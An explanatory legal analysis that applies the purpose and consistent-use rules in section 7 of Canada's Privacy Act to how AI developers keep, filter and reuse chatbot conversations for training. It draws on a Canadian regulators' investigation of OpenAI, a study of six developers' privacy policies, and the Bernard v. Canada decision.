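# Applying the Canadian Privacy Act's purpose and consent rules to AI developers' reuse of user conversations

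## The government rule and what happens to a chatbot conversation

The Privacy Act, in force since 1983, governs how Canada's federal departments, agencies and Crown corporations (state-owned companies) handle personal information. Under the Act, personal information is information about an identifiable individual, including other people's opinions about that individual. Section 7 limits how an institution may use this information after collecting it. For example, a tax office that gathered a file to assess someone's income tax is not free to use the file for any purpose it likes.

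Companies that run AI chatbots hold records that can be just as revealing. People tell chatbots about their debts and symptoms, and some developers, including OpenAI, train later models on part of what users type. The Privacy Act does not apply to those companies, but if a tax office may not reuse a file for any purpose it likes, should an AI developer be able to reuse a chat? The answer depends largely on how the government rule works in detail and what a developer does with a conversation after the user has read the reply.

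### What section 7 permits

Section 7 of the Government of Canada's *Privacy Act* (1985; text current to 28 May 2024) prohibits a government institution from using personal information under its control without the individual's consent, with two exceptions. Paragraph (a) permits use "for the purpose for which the information was obtained or compiled" or "for a use consistent with that purpose". Paragraph (b) permits use for a purpose for which the information could be disclosed to the institution under subsection 8(2), which lists permitted disclosures.

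Control is broader than possession, so a department can keep control of files that it hires a contractor to store or process, and section 7 then still binds the department. The words "obtained or compiled" cover both information a person provided and information officials put together from other records. The prohibition also applies to every use, including uses that lead to no decision about anybody. Several neighbouring duties in the Act are narrower, which matters for machine learning.

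The phrase "consistent with that purpose" is hard to interpret. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that writes administrative rules for federal departments, gives a working definition in its *Policy on Privacy Protection* (2022). Under this definition, a consistent use has a reasonable and direct connection to the original purpose, so close that the individual would expect the use even if nobody had stated it. The courts have their own test for the phrase.

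Take the tax file again. Assessing this year's return is the original purpose. Checking next year's return against it is very likely a consistent use, since most people would expect a tax office to do that. Handing the file to a recruitment team that wants to find accountants is neither, and the office would need either the taxpayer's consent or an entry on the 8(2) list. (The Income Tax Act adds secrecy rules of its own, so a real tax office works under tighter limits than the Privacy Act alone would impose.)

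### The sections around it

Section 4 restricts collection to personal information that relates directly to an operating program or activity of the institution. Without this restriction, an institution could collect whatever it wanted and choose a purpose afterwards, and the limit on use would do little. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Privacy Practices* (2024) goes further than the statute by requiring officials to be able to show that the information is necessary for the program. It also treats information that an institution creates about a person as collected, so a risk score that an analyst calculates from a tax file is subject to the same limits as the file. An institution that lacks legal authority to collect information cannot rely on consent instead.

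Under section 5, an institution that intends to use information in a decision about a person must collect it from that person wherever possible. When it collects information from the people it concerns, it must also tell them why, unless doing so would produce inaccurate answers or defeat the purpose of collecting. The directive requires the notice to include further details, such as any consistent uses, the consequences of refusing, and the right to complain to the Privacy Commissioner. The notice provides a dated record of the original purpose, which anyone who later doubts a use can check.

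Section 6 covers retention, accuracy and disposal, and its retention rule sets a minimum period rather than a maximum. An institution that has used information to make a decision about a person must keep it long enough for that person to ask for it, and the regulations require at least two years. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires officials to get the person's consent before destroying the information sooner, unless legislation expressly authorises the disposal. Institutions must also take all reasonable steps to keep information used in such decisions accurate, up to date and complete.

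Disclosure normally needs consent, but subsection 8(2) lists thirteen grounds on which an institution may disclose personal information without it. These include disclosures to comply with a court order, as authorised by another federal statute, to investigative bodies that apply in writing, under law enforcement agreements with provinces and foreign states, for internal audit, and to members of Parliament who are helping a constituent. The last ground is broad, because it lets the head of an institution disclose information when, in the head's opinion, the public interest clearly outweighs the invasion of privacy or disclosure would clearly benefit the individual.

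Because paragraph 7(b) incorporates this list, the permitted disclosures also widen the permitted uses. In the plainest case, a department receives a file from another department for an audit and uses it for that audit. But Parliament wrote "may be disclosed" rather than "was disclosed", which leaves room for a wider reading, under which an institution may use its own files for any purpose that would have justified disclosing them to it.

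The ground for disclosure closest to model training is research. An institution may disclose identifiable information for research or statistics if its head is satisfied that the work cannot reasonably be done without information in identifiable form, and if the recipient undertakes in writing not to disclose it later in a form that could reasonably be expected to identify the person. A researcher can easily keep that promise when publishing a table of averages, but less easily when releasing a language model trained on the files, because a model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text.

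Sections 9, 10 and 11 cover record-keeping. Under section 10, an institution must organise its personal information into personal information banks if it uses that information in decisions about people, or if staff retrieve it by a name or an identifying number. A bank is a body of records that the institution has to catalogue, and it need not be a single database. Under section 11, the government publishes an index of all the banks at least once a year. Each entry includes the purposes for which the institution obtained the information, the uses consistent with those purposes, and the standards for keeping and destroying the information. A citizen can look up an entry before dealing with the program.

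Under section 9, if an institution uses information from a personal information bank in a way that the index does not list, it must keep a record of that use and attach the record to the information. If it regards the unlisted use as consistent with the original purpose, it must also notify the Commissioner promptly and add the use to the next edition of the index. It does not have to wait for the Commissioner's approval.

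### Impact assessments and privacy protocols

Treasury Board policy supplements the statute and divides uses of personal information by whether they feed into decisions about individuals. An administrative purpose is the use of information about a person in a decision-making process that directly affects them, such as confirming their identity or determining whether they qualify for a benefit. For these uses, an institution must complete a privacy impact assessment, a written study of the privacy risks and how officials will reduce them. Once officials have approved the assessment, they send it to the Treasury Board Secretariat and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), the federal regulator, and publish a summary.

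The policy gives research, statistics, audit and evaluation as examples of non-administrative purposes, meaning uses of information that will not lead to a decision about the person it describes. For these uses, the institution prepares a privacy protocol, which is a set of documented safeguards. Under the directive, the institution sends the protocol to the Secretariat and the OPC when it registers, modifies or transfers an information bank in connection with the program. The duty to publish summaries applies to impact assessments.

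If a department wanted to train a language model on old case files, with no plan to decide anything about the people in them, the purpose would appear to be non-administrative, so a protocol would be enough. The training would not trigger the accuracy and minimum-retention duties in section 6 either, because they depend on administrative use. Section 7, the central rule, would still apply in full, but without many of the requirements that make compliance easy to check. If the department later used the model to help decide who gets a benefit, that use would be administrative and would call for an impact assessment.

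### One conversation, from answer to successor model

An invented case illustrates the developer's side. A woman in Halifax is behind on her taxes. She pastes a letter from the Canada Revenue Agency into a chatbot, asks for help with a reply, and explains that she filed late because she was looking after her brother, who has severe depression. The agency may soon hold the same facts in its own file, subject to the rules above.

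*Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) is the most detailed official account of what a developer does with such a message. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada carried out the investigation with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, and it ended in findings against the company. It covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began, which OpenAI has since replaced. The regulators interviewed employees and tested the product from the outside, but OpenAI refused their request to examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. Much of the account of what happens inside the company therefore relies on what OpenAI told them.

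The chatbot first answers the woman's message using a language model, a program containing a very large number of numerical weights that encode statistical relationships between pieces of text. The system breaks her message into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and runs them through the model to produce one new token. It repeats the process, including the tokens it has already produced, until the reply is complete. Ordinary answering does not change the weights. If the developer deleted everything at this point, the conversation would have no effect on any later model.

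The developer keeps a log, a stored copy of the exchange, usually with an account identifier and a time. The woman benefits from it when she reopens the chat the next day. OpenAI's data from user interactions include the messages in both directions, any images or files the user uploads, and any feedback on whether a reply was helpful. All of this is conversation data, including the letter from the tax agency and her own words.

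Retention is how long the developer keeps the log before deleting it. It varies by developer, product and user settings, and copies of the same conversation in different systems may have different retention periods. The user can see only the copy in her chat history, and deleting it may not delete a copy that engineers have already placed in a training dataset.

Meanwhile, automated tools may screen the exchange for abuse, usually with a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as fraud or threats of violence. Most conversations pass without further attention. When a classifier flags one, it may go to human review, where an employee or contractor reads it and decides whether the user broke the rules. Classifiers make mistakes, and one that looks for signs of self-harm could plausibly flag a message about severe depression. People may also read conversations to judge how good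 the replies were, and in either case a stranger learns about the brother.

Engineers next choose a subset of the logs for training, perhaps conversations on subjects that the model handles badly, and remove material they do not want. According to the regulators, OpenAI separates the chosen conversations from users' accounts, takes out those of users who have opted out of training, and filters for personal identifiers. The text can still contain identifying details after these steps. For example, a filter can remove the brother's name but leave his former employer, his street and the month of his hospital stay. OpenAI told the regulators that removing all personal information from training text is neither feasible nor desirable, since a model has to learn how such information fits into a sentence. Only the account holder can opt out of training, so the brother, who has no account, has no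 setting to change.

What remains can go into fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The model is first pre-trained on a much larger body of text, where it learns to predict the next token. The pre-training dataset for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ran to trillions of words. More than 99 percent of it was publicly accessible data, and the rest was licensed. User conversations were added during fine-tuning, which uses little data but has a large effect on how the model behaves.

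One form of fine-tuning is supervised learning, which uses prompts paired with good replies. In OpenAI's case, human trainers wrote the replies. For each token of a good reply, the training software computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total penalty. Developers often count only the reply's tokens, so the user's message serves as context and the model is not trained to reproduce it. But the reply can repeat personal details from the message. A good draft of a letter to the tax agency would mention the brother's illness, so the model would be trained to produce text that includes it.

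The other form uses ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, trainers rank several replies to the same prompt. Ranking every reply by hand would take far too long, so developers commonly use the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies in the trainers' place. If reply A has the score a and reply B has the score b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the human rankings as closely as possible. The main model then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

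The woman's message may be one of the prompts for which trainers rank replies. If she clicked the thumbs-down button, her rating may also be used as evidence of what people dislike. Either way, her data can influence two models, including the reward model, an internal tool she will never use directly.

The next stage is evaluation, in which the developer tests a new version on a fixed set of prompts before release and compares the results with the old version's. Some of the prompts may come from real conversations, since users ask things that test designers do not think of. Testing a model on these prompts is a use of the conversations even though it does not change the model's weights, and the results can determine which version the public gets.

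Finally, developers may reuse a dataset of conversations to train later models, since data that was useful once is likely to be useful again. They can also train a new model on an older model's replies, which may carry over the influence of a conversation even if the conversation itself is not reused. The OPC and its provincial partners found that OpenAI had kept the datasets it assembled before ChatGPT's launch and was still training models on them. Those datasets cannot have contained ChatGPT users' conversations, but a developer could keep and reuse conversations in the same way.

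By this stage the conversation has served several purposes, and the woman had only the first in mind. OpenAI told the regulators that it uses user interaction data to provide, maintain and analyse its services and, unless the user has opted out, to improve them, develop new ones and conduct research. It also listed business transfers, in which it might analyse the data to show a prospective partner or buyer how people use its products.

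If a federal department ran the chatbot and handled conversations in the same way, the logs would form a personal information bank under the Privacy Act, because staff could retrieve them by account. The public index would have to list their purposes and consistent uses. If nobody can retrieve the filtered training set's contents by name or number, and nobody uses the set to make decisions about individuals, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat would have the department describe it as a "class of personal information" instead. The duty in section 9 to record unlisted uses refers to information in a bank, so a department could argue that separating conversations from accounts had taken the training set outside that duty. Section 7 would still apply to any text that identified someone. A private-sector version of the rule that copied the Act's wording would have the same gap.

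### Which statute binds whom

No federal department runs ChatGPT, so different rules apply. The Privacy Act covers more than 250 federal institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *2026 Review of the Privacy Act* (2026), but it does not cover businesses. Most businesses fall under a separate federal law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which applies to organisations that collect, use or disclose personal information in the course of commercial activity. PIPEDA relies on consent and also requires that a company's purposes be ones a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

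Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have their own private-sector privacy statutes. In British Columbia, for example, a federal exemption order places a company's handling of information within the province under the provincial act instead of the privacy part of PIPEDA. Nova Scotia has no general equivalent, so PIPEDA governs the conversation from Halifax. If the woman had written from Montreal, the developer would also have had to answer to Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI).

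OpenAI argued that the federal and British Columbian regulators could not both have jurisdiction, and that Canadian law did not apply to its work before ChatGPT became available in Canada on 30 November 2022. The OPC and the provincial offices rejected both arguments. PIPEDA applies to a foreign company that has a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, and the regulators found such a connection in OpenAI's Canadian users and subscribers, its terms of service, and its use of Canadians' information to develop the product. They also found that the earlier development work was inseparable from the commercial service that followed.

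OpenAI also argued that the statutes do not cover outputs that people create for personal or domestic purposes. The regulators replied that this exemption protects individuals who handle information for those purposes, not a company doing business. So the woman broke no privacy law by describing her brother's illness to a chatbot, but the company that stores the description has to comply with the statute.

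The two regimes meet in government contracts. If a tax official uses a commercial chatbot to summarise a file, the department remains responsible for the file under the Privacy Act. The Treasury Board directive requires a department to have a contract or similar agreement with appropriate safeguards before it discloses personal information to a company. Agreements that took effect or changed substantially after 26 October 2022 must name the specific purposes of the disclosure, limit further use, provide for disposal, and preserve the department's control over the information. An AI developer that wants federal customers therefore already has to accept purpose limits similar to those in section 7, though by contract and only for those customers' data.

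### Where reform stands in December 2026

Both federal statutes are up for replacement or revision. For the private sector, the government introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. It would replace the privacy part of PIPEDA with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. This is the third attempt in six years. Bill C-11 died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021, and Bill C-27 died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, says the new act would codify PIPEDA's principles and still rely on consent. Bill C-27 had included a separate statute on artificial intelligence, and Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* notes that C-36 does not. Any limit on training with conversations would therefore have to come from the general privacy rules.

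The bill has moved slowly. Parliament's record listed it as awaiting second reading debate over the summer, and in late October Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, still counted privacy reform among the digital bills under debate. Even if the bill passes soon, Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) gives about 2030 as the expected date for it to take effect, with a new regulator enforcing it instead of the OPC. As of December 2026, and probably for some years yet, PIPEDA is the federal law AI developers must satisfy.

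Reform of the Privacy Act is at an earlier stage. The Treasury Board Secretariat is reviewing the Act, and the government took comments until 10 July and scheduled a report for the winter of 2026–27 (Government of Canada, 2026). Some of the proposals would strengthen the procedures described above by legally requiring impact assessments for decisions about people and replacing the information banks with a central registry. Where possible, notices would be published before institutions collect or share data.

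The first proposal in the Secretariat's paper would let institutions reuse personal information, and share it with each other and with provincial and municipal partners, without consent if doing so clearly served a public interest or directly benefited individuals. They would have to use only what is necessary, choose the least intrusive method and apply strong safeguards. Existing sharing for research, audit and investigations would have to meet the same conditions, so the proposal would loosen the main rule but tighten some of the current exceptions. The Secretariat argues that people are tired of giving the same details to different programs. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) announced in August that Commissioner Philippe Dufresne supported many of the measures in the paper, including the recognition of privacy as a fundamental right.

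## Who sets the purpose of collection, and how specific it must be

The conditions in section 7 (a consistent use, a purpose covered by subsection 8(2), or consent) matter only for uses outside the original purpose. A broad enough description of that purpose covers every use, so the strength of the rule depends on who writes the description and how precise it has to be.

### Purposes from a statute and purposes from a company

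A federal institution's purpose for collecting personal information starts with legislation, because the institution may collect only what an authorised program demonstrably needs. Suppose a tax office wanted taxpayers' letters to train a writing assistant. It would have to identify the law that authorises such a program and show why the program needs the letters. If no law authorised the program, taxpayers' consent could not make the collection lawful.

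Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive, officials draft the public index entry, including the wording of the purpose, before a new collection begins, and submit it to the Secretariat. The notice to individuals must give the purpose and the legal authority. If officials later want to use the information in a way that is inconsistent with that purpose and not on the 8(2) list, they must ask for consent to that particular use. The request must state the specific information involved, any consequences of refusing and any alternatives, and officials must document the answer.

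A department cannot widen its own mandate by rewriting a notice. Parliament can still authorise a very broad program, however, and a department can describe a narrow program in general terms.

An AI developer sets its own purposes for collecting personal information, since no statute creates ChatGPT or defines what it is for. But PIPEDA's reasonable-person test rules out certain purposes, and Quebec's private-sector act requires a company to determine its purposes before collecting information and to prove that they are serious and legitimate.

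### One purpose or several

OpenAI listed several purposes for conversation data, including running its services, improving them and supporting business transfers. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial partners recorded the list but assessed the purposes together, as developing, implementing, continuing to advance and operating ChatGPT, which they shortened to "development and deployment".

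The regulators found the combined purpose appropriate. They accepted that some conversations may be necessary for fine-tuning, and that the benefits were proportionate to the privacy risk that remained after OpenAI's safeguards. Those safeguards included filtering and opt-outs. OpenAI also said that it used only a small subset of conversations and had told its human trainers to leave out anything that could be personal information. The filter it used at the time could miss sensitive material such as opinions, but the regulators thought the safeguards together reduced the risk significantly. They rejected this part of the complaint, although they found separately that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent.

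Quebec's regulator, the CAI, looked at the listed purposes more closely because Quebec's act required it to. It accepted research and development as a legitimate purpose, provided the work was linked to the overall objective of making a chatbot available to the public. This condition would probably exclude using conversations to build a credit-scoring product, but it would not exclude using them to train the next chatbot.

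If "development and deployment" counted as the original purpose under section 7, training on the Halifax woman's message about her taxes and her brother's depression would be a use for that purpose. Whether she expected it would be irrelevant, because expectations matter only for the consistent-use test, which would not apply. The same would be true if the original purpose were "improving our services".

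However, the regulators were not applying section 7. They grouped the purposes to decide whether OpenAI's overall project was appropriate under the private-sector statutes, which treat consent as a separate requirement. They also distinguished answering from training to some extent, accepting at the outset that OpenAI has to collect a message to reply to it, and then assessing the use of messages for development separately. Their grouping therefore weakly supports the view that answering a user and training on the answer are a single purpose.

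### Testing a purpose for breadth

A company can also do the grouping itself when it drafts its policy. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one way developers cope with purpose limits, by wording their notices so generally that they could cover almost any use of a product.

In their joint *Guidelines for obtaining meaningful consent*, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the Alberta and British Columbia regulators tell companies to describe purposes in meaningful language, to avoid "vagueness like 'service improvement'", and to distinguish purposes that are integral to the service from those that are not. A company may require people to accept a use of their personal information as a condition of service only if the service requires that use. For any other use, it generally has to offer a choice.

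This gives two tests. A purpose is specific if a reader can tell whether a given use falls within it, and separable if the developer could give users what they asked for without pursuing it. The wordings below are invented examples, ordered roughly from narrow to broad.

| Stated purpose | Does it cover training a later model? | Is it specific? | Is it separable from answering the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
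| "To answer your message" | No | Yes | No |
| "To answer your messages, save your chat history and detect abuse" | No | Fairly, though "detect abuse" could mean software or a human reader | In part |
| "To train future versions of this chatbot on the text of your conversations" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "To improve our services" | Probably | No | Yes |
| "To develop and operate our products" | Yes | No | Only the development part |
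| "For our business purposes" | Yes | No | Nobody could say |

"To improve our services" fails the first test because it covers too many different things. It could mean fixing a fault that cut off the woman's reply, training a model on her letter, or using her letter to design a new product for accountants. She might welcome the first and object to the others, but the wording does not distinguish them. "To develop and operate our products" also combines operation, which she needs, with development, which she doesn't, so she cannot refuse development without losing the service.

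The wording about training future versions is clear, but it shows why specificity is not enough. If the rule required only a clear statement, a developer could comply by adding a sentence to its policy for each new use. A long list of precise purposes can permit as much as one vague purpose. The separability test prevents this. The chatbot can answer the woman without training on her message, so training would have to be a separate purpose, which she could refuse. The test would place some of the limits on a company that legal authority places on a department.

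The guidelines allow a company to adopt a new purpose if it notifies users and obtains their consent before the change takes effect. This addresses developers' reasonable objection that they often cannot predict what they will learn from conversations or which uses will turn out to be valuable. Fixing every purpose on the first day could block useful research, including safety research. Developers still face delay and some refusals, and users may tire of the notices.

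### What six developers' policies contained

King and colleagues at Stanford University studied how developers describe their purposes in practice. They examined the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. For each company, they started with the main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to any document that covered the chatbot. They also opened a new account with each service and collected the policies shown during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. They found 28 documents in total.

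The researchers then coded the documents, labelling passages by the practice each described. They took most of their categories from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which all six companies must follow in California, and some from European data protection law. They added others for practices that neither covers, such as the use of training data. A second team member reviewed each person's coding. The team did the work by hand because they considered language models too unreliable for the task.

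They concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' conversations by default. This conclusion is tentative mainly because Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training. The evidence for Amazon was a notice in the chatbot's interface, under which Amazon may review and retain interactions to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models". That wording treats operating the service and training on users' conversations as a single purpose.

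Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept conversations indefinitely. The other three had time limits for ordinary conversations, but every company seemed to keep some data without limit, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. The rules for children varied more. Anthropic did not accept users under 18, though it did not verify ages at sign-up. Microsoft accepted them but excluded their conversations from training, and Google trained on conversations from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI allowed teenagers to open accounts and did not describe any special treatment for them. The researchers' inference that these companies probably train on teenagers' conversations too is plausible, but it is based only on that omission.

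Some companies also combined data across products. Microsoft listed Bing, MSN, interactions with advertisements and its Copilot chatbot as sources of training data. Meta included posts, photos and captions from its other services, but not private messages. A person who posted a holiday photo years before Meta had a chatbot is very unlikely to have had AI training in mind.

The purposes were also hard to find. To establish OpenAI's practices, the researchers had to read its main policy, a data processing addendum and four pages of frequently asked questions. Companies usually email users about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary documents, so a developer could alter a purpose without most users knowing. An investigator looking into a federal department could start from the fixed wording in the index entry and the notice. With OpenAI's six documents,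 which can change at different times, it may be unclear which one contains the original purpose.

Even careful readers struggled with this material, and the paper is not fully consistent. In the text, Google offers no clear way to opt out of training, but a table lists one. The text also includes OpenAI among the companies that may train on uploaded files, while the table has "not specified". The study covers a small sample of six large American companies, which does not include xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. Apart from a late update for Anthropic, the findings describe a single month. A study of policies can establish only what companies have disclosed, which may be more or less than what they do.

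### The terms in December 2026

The table below gives the terms for consumer accounts. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic are based on their 2026 documents. Those for Google, Meta and Microsoft come from King and colleagues' May 2025 review, and these three companies may have changed their terms since.

| Developer | Trains on chats by default? | Can users opt out? | How long it keeps chats | Notable exceptions |
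|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | Yes | Yes, for new conversations | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Keeps some deleted data for safety or legal reasons; text already separated from the account for training can remain |
| Anthropic (2026) | Yes | Yes | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Can still train on chats that users rate or that its systems flag |
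| Google (May 2025) | Yes | Unclear | 18 months, which users can change to 3 or 36 | Keeps chats seen by human reviewers for three years |
| Meta (May 2025) | Yes | No clear route | As long as Meta considers necessary | Also trains on posts, photos and captions from other products |
| Microsoft (May 2025) | Yes | Yes | Limited, except for some data | Excludes the contents of uploaded files and chats from signed-in users under 18 |

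OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 10 September, lists nine purposes. One is "to improve and develop our Services and conduct research", with new features as the example. Further down, the policy gives training as an example of improving the services. This is very close to the "service improvement" wording that the Canadian regulators advise against, although the policy does name training and links to instructions for refusing it.

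The list also includes personalising advertisements for people on OpenAI's Free and Go plans, subject to their settings. Advertising was not among the main purposes that OpenAI gave the Canadian regulators for conversation data. A company that writes its own purposes can add one whenever its business model changes, but a government department would need a law allowing it before it could sell advertising based on tax files.

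Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), opting out keeps new conversations out of training, but OpenAI makes no such promise about earlier ones. Users can also choose a Temporary Chat, which OpenAI does not use for training and normally deletes within 30 days.

The exceptions to Anthropic's training opt-out are especially relevant to purpose. The consumer terms, as copied by the tracker ConductAtlas in *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*, allow the company to use conversations to provide and improve its services and to develop other products, including by training models. Users can opt out of training, but Anthropic may still train on a conversation if the user gives feedback on it or if it is flagged for safety review. ConductAtlas' summary of the privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026 describes the same exceptions.

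The woman in Halifax might switch training off, then click the thumbs-down button to report that the chatbot put the wrong filing deadline in a letter. Anthropic may then train on the material she rated, which could include what she wrote about her brother. She clicked to report a mistake, but under the terms her click also serves a broader purpose. Safety flags are a harder case. Anthropic uses flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content and for safety research, and if every abusive user could opt out, the company would lose many of the examples it needs most. This justifies a separate safety purpose, but it doesn't explain why that purpose should extend to training models for other uses.

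### Business customers already have a purpose limit

Developers treat business customers differently from consumers. OpenAI trains on data from ChatGPT Team, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software, only if the organisation opts in. Anthropic likewise excluded its business, government, education and API services when it began training on most consumer users' conversations by default in 2025.

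The contracts also change who sets the purpose. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, a commercial customer is the controller, which decides what personal data is for, and Anthropic is the processor, which handles the data on the customer's behalf. The developer is then in a similar position to a contractor holding files for a federal department. If the Halifax woman's accountant pasted her letter into a business account, the developer would not train on it unless the accountant's firm had agreed, but if she pasted it into her own account, it would be available for training unless she had found and changed the setting. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system.

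This is good evidence that a developer doesn't need to train on users' questions to answer them. It can answer a business customer's question without training on it, and there is no obvious technical reason it could not do the same for everyone. Payment doesn't fully explain why businesses and consumers are treated differently, since Anthropic's 2025 change covered the paid Pro and Max plans as well as the free one. Bargaining power is a more likely explanation, because a bank can refuse to sign a contract that exposes its clients' files, while an individual can only accept the standard terms or leave.

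A developer could answer that its business tier depends on its consumer tier, because business customers benefit from models trained on other people's conversations, and every customer might get a worse product if no conversations were available. The Canadian regulators accepted that training may need some user data, which supports part of this argument. But developers can need some conversations without needing any particular person's. OpenAI used only a small subset even when training was on by default, and both companies continue to serve people who opt out. The argument would be stronger if so few people volunteered that the models got worse, but the developers would have to show that this had happened.

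### When a developer changes the purpose later

Anthropic's 2025 policy change is an example of a company altering a purpose after users had signed up. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic committed not to train on users' conversations unless they were flagged for safety review, the user had reported them, or the user had explicitly opted in. In late August 2025, it announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as a new choice for users that would help the company build more capable models and better safeguards against scams and abuse.

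Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up window and had until 8 October, extended from 28 September, to respond. After that, they had to choose before they could keep using the chatbot. Those who allowed training also accepted a retention period of five years instead of 30 days. Wheeler (2025), writing for a project that tracks companies' terms, reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that training had been off unless users enabled it and was now on unless they disabled it. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, a log of later revisions, describes the setting as something users "choose to allow". Both descriptions have some basis, because users had to respond to the pop-up but agreed to training if they left the setting unchanged.

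The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had already warned companies about quietly changing their terms to permit AI training. The FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), a February blog post, stated that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it adopts looser data practices and informs people only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) pointed out that companies already needed people's affirmative consent to apply a material change to data they held.

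An older case involving Gateway Learning, an education company, illustrates the principle. The company had promised not to sell or rent customers' information without their consent, and later revised its privacy policy. According to the FTC, it continued to rent out information collected under the earlier promise, without contacting those customers or drawing attention to the revision on its website. The FTC objected that the company had broken its promise and had applied the new policy to information collected under the old one.

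The FTC's 2024 warning seems to still stand after a change in the agency's leadership. Privacy Security Academy (2025), a training provider, listed it as current guidance in November 2025. In August 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy statement on AI that would not let companies bury important disclosures in their terms of service (Holland & Knight, 2026). The proposal concerns how AI systems behave rather than how developers reuse data, but its approach to fine print is the same as the 2024 warning's.

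Anthropic notified users directly of its change and applied the new terms only to new or resumed conversations, so the change was not fully retroactive. The FTC warned mainly against broken promises and hidden changes. Its warning therefore applies much less to a company that openly announces a broader purpose.

A rule like section 7 would have done little by itself to restrict training on new conversations, because Anthropic had stated that purpose before collecting them. Only a further requirement, such as separability, would have made training a distinct choice. The rule would have limited old conversations that nobody reopened to their original purpose, but Anthropic left those out of training anyway.

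Resumed conversations are the difficult case. Suppose the woman had described her brother's illness to Anthropic's chatbot in May 2025, when the policy ruled out training without her permission, and returned to the same conversation in November with one more question. Anthropic's terms make no exception for the earlier messages in a resumed conversation, so her November question could allow Anthropic to train on the whole conversation. Under section 7, the purpose that applied in May would still govern the May messages. To train on them, Anthropic would need her consent or would have to show that training was consistent with answering her. She might well not realise that her follow-up question had changed anything.

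## What counts as a consistent use

An institution that wants to use personal information for a new purpose without the person's consent will usually argue that the new use is consistent with the original purpose. The Privacy Act does not define "consistent use." Federal judges interpreted the term in scattered cases for about thirty years before the Supreme Court of Canada gave a general test in 2014, in a dispute over whether a tax agency could give an employee's home telephone number to a union she had not joined.

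### Bernard v. Canada

Elizabeth Bernard was a "Rand" employee at the Canada Revenue Agency, which meant she paid union dues and the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada had to represent her, although she was not a member. The dispute began in 2007, according to *Bernard v. Canada (Attorney General), 2014 SCC 13* (2014), a case summary by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The union complained to the federal labour board that the agency would not hand over home contact details for the employees it represented. The board agreed with the union and told the two sides to work out how much of this information the union needed. They settled on home addresses and telephone numbers, updated every three months, and the board turned their agreement into an order.

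Bernard learned of the order afterwards and challenged it. The Federal Court of Appeal sent the case back because the board had adopted the agreement without examining its effect on privacy. The board reached the same result, with more safeguards, and Bernard took her case to the Supreme Court of Canada. The court dismissed her appeal on 7 February 2014, according to its record of the proceedings, *Elizabeth Bernard v. Attorney General of Canada, et al*.

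The legal question was about disclosure, but the answer also applies to use, because paragraphs 7(a) and 8(2)(a) permit use and disclosure in the same words. A consistent use does not have to be identical to the original purpose. *Case In Point*, a note by the law firm Hicks Morley, quotes the Court as requiring only "a sufficiently direct connection between the purpose and the proposed use". The connection must be direct enough that an employee would reasonably expect that the information could be used in that way.

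The Court found that the agency collected home contact details partly to reach employees about the terms and conditions of their employment. The union wanted the details for much the same reason. It owed legal duties to every employee it represented, including those who had declined to join, and might need to reach them quickly. Work addresses and telephones were inadequate because the employer could monitor them.

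The order came with six safeguards. The union could use the details only to represent employees, could share them only with the officials who did that work, and had to follow the principles of the Privacy Act. It also had to encrypt the lists or protect them with a password, and dispose of each one when an update arrived. Finally, the agency had to tell new employees when they were appointed that it would share their details. An employee who has received this notice can hardly claim that the disclosure was unexpected, so an institution can partly create the expectation that a court will later use to judge whether a disclosure was a consistent use.

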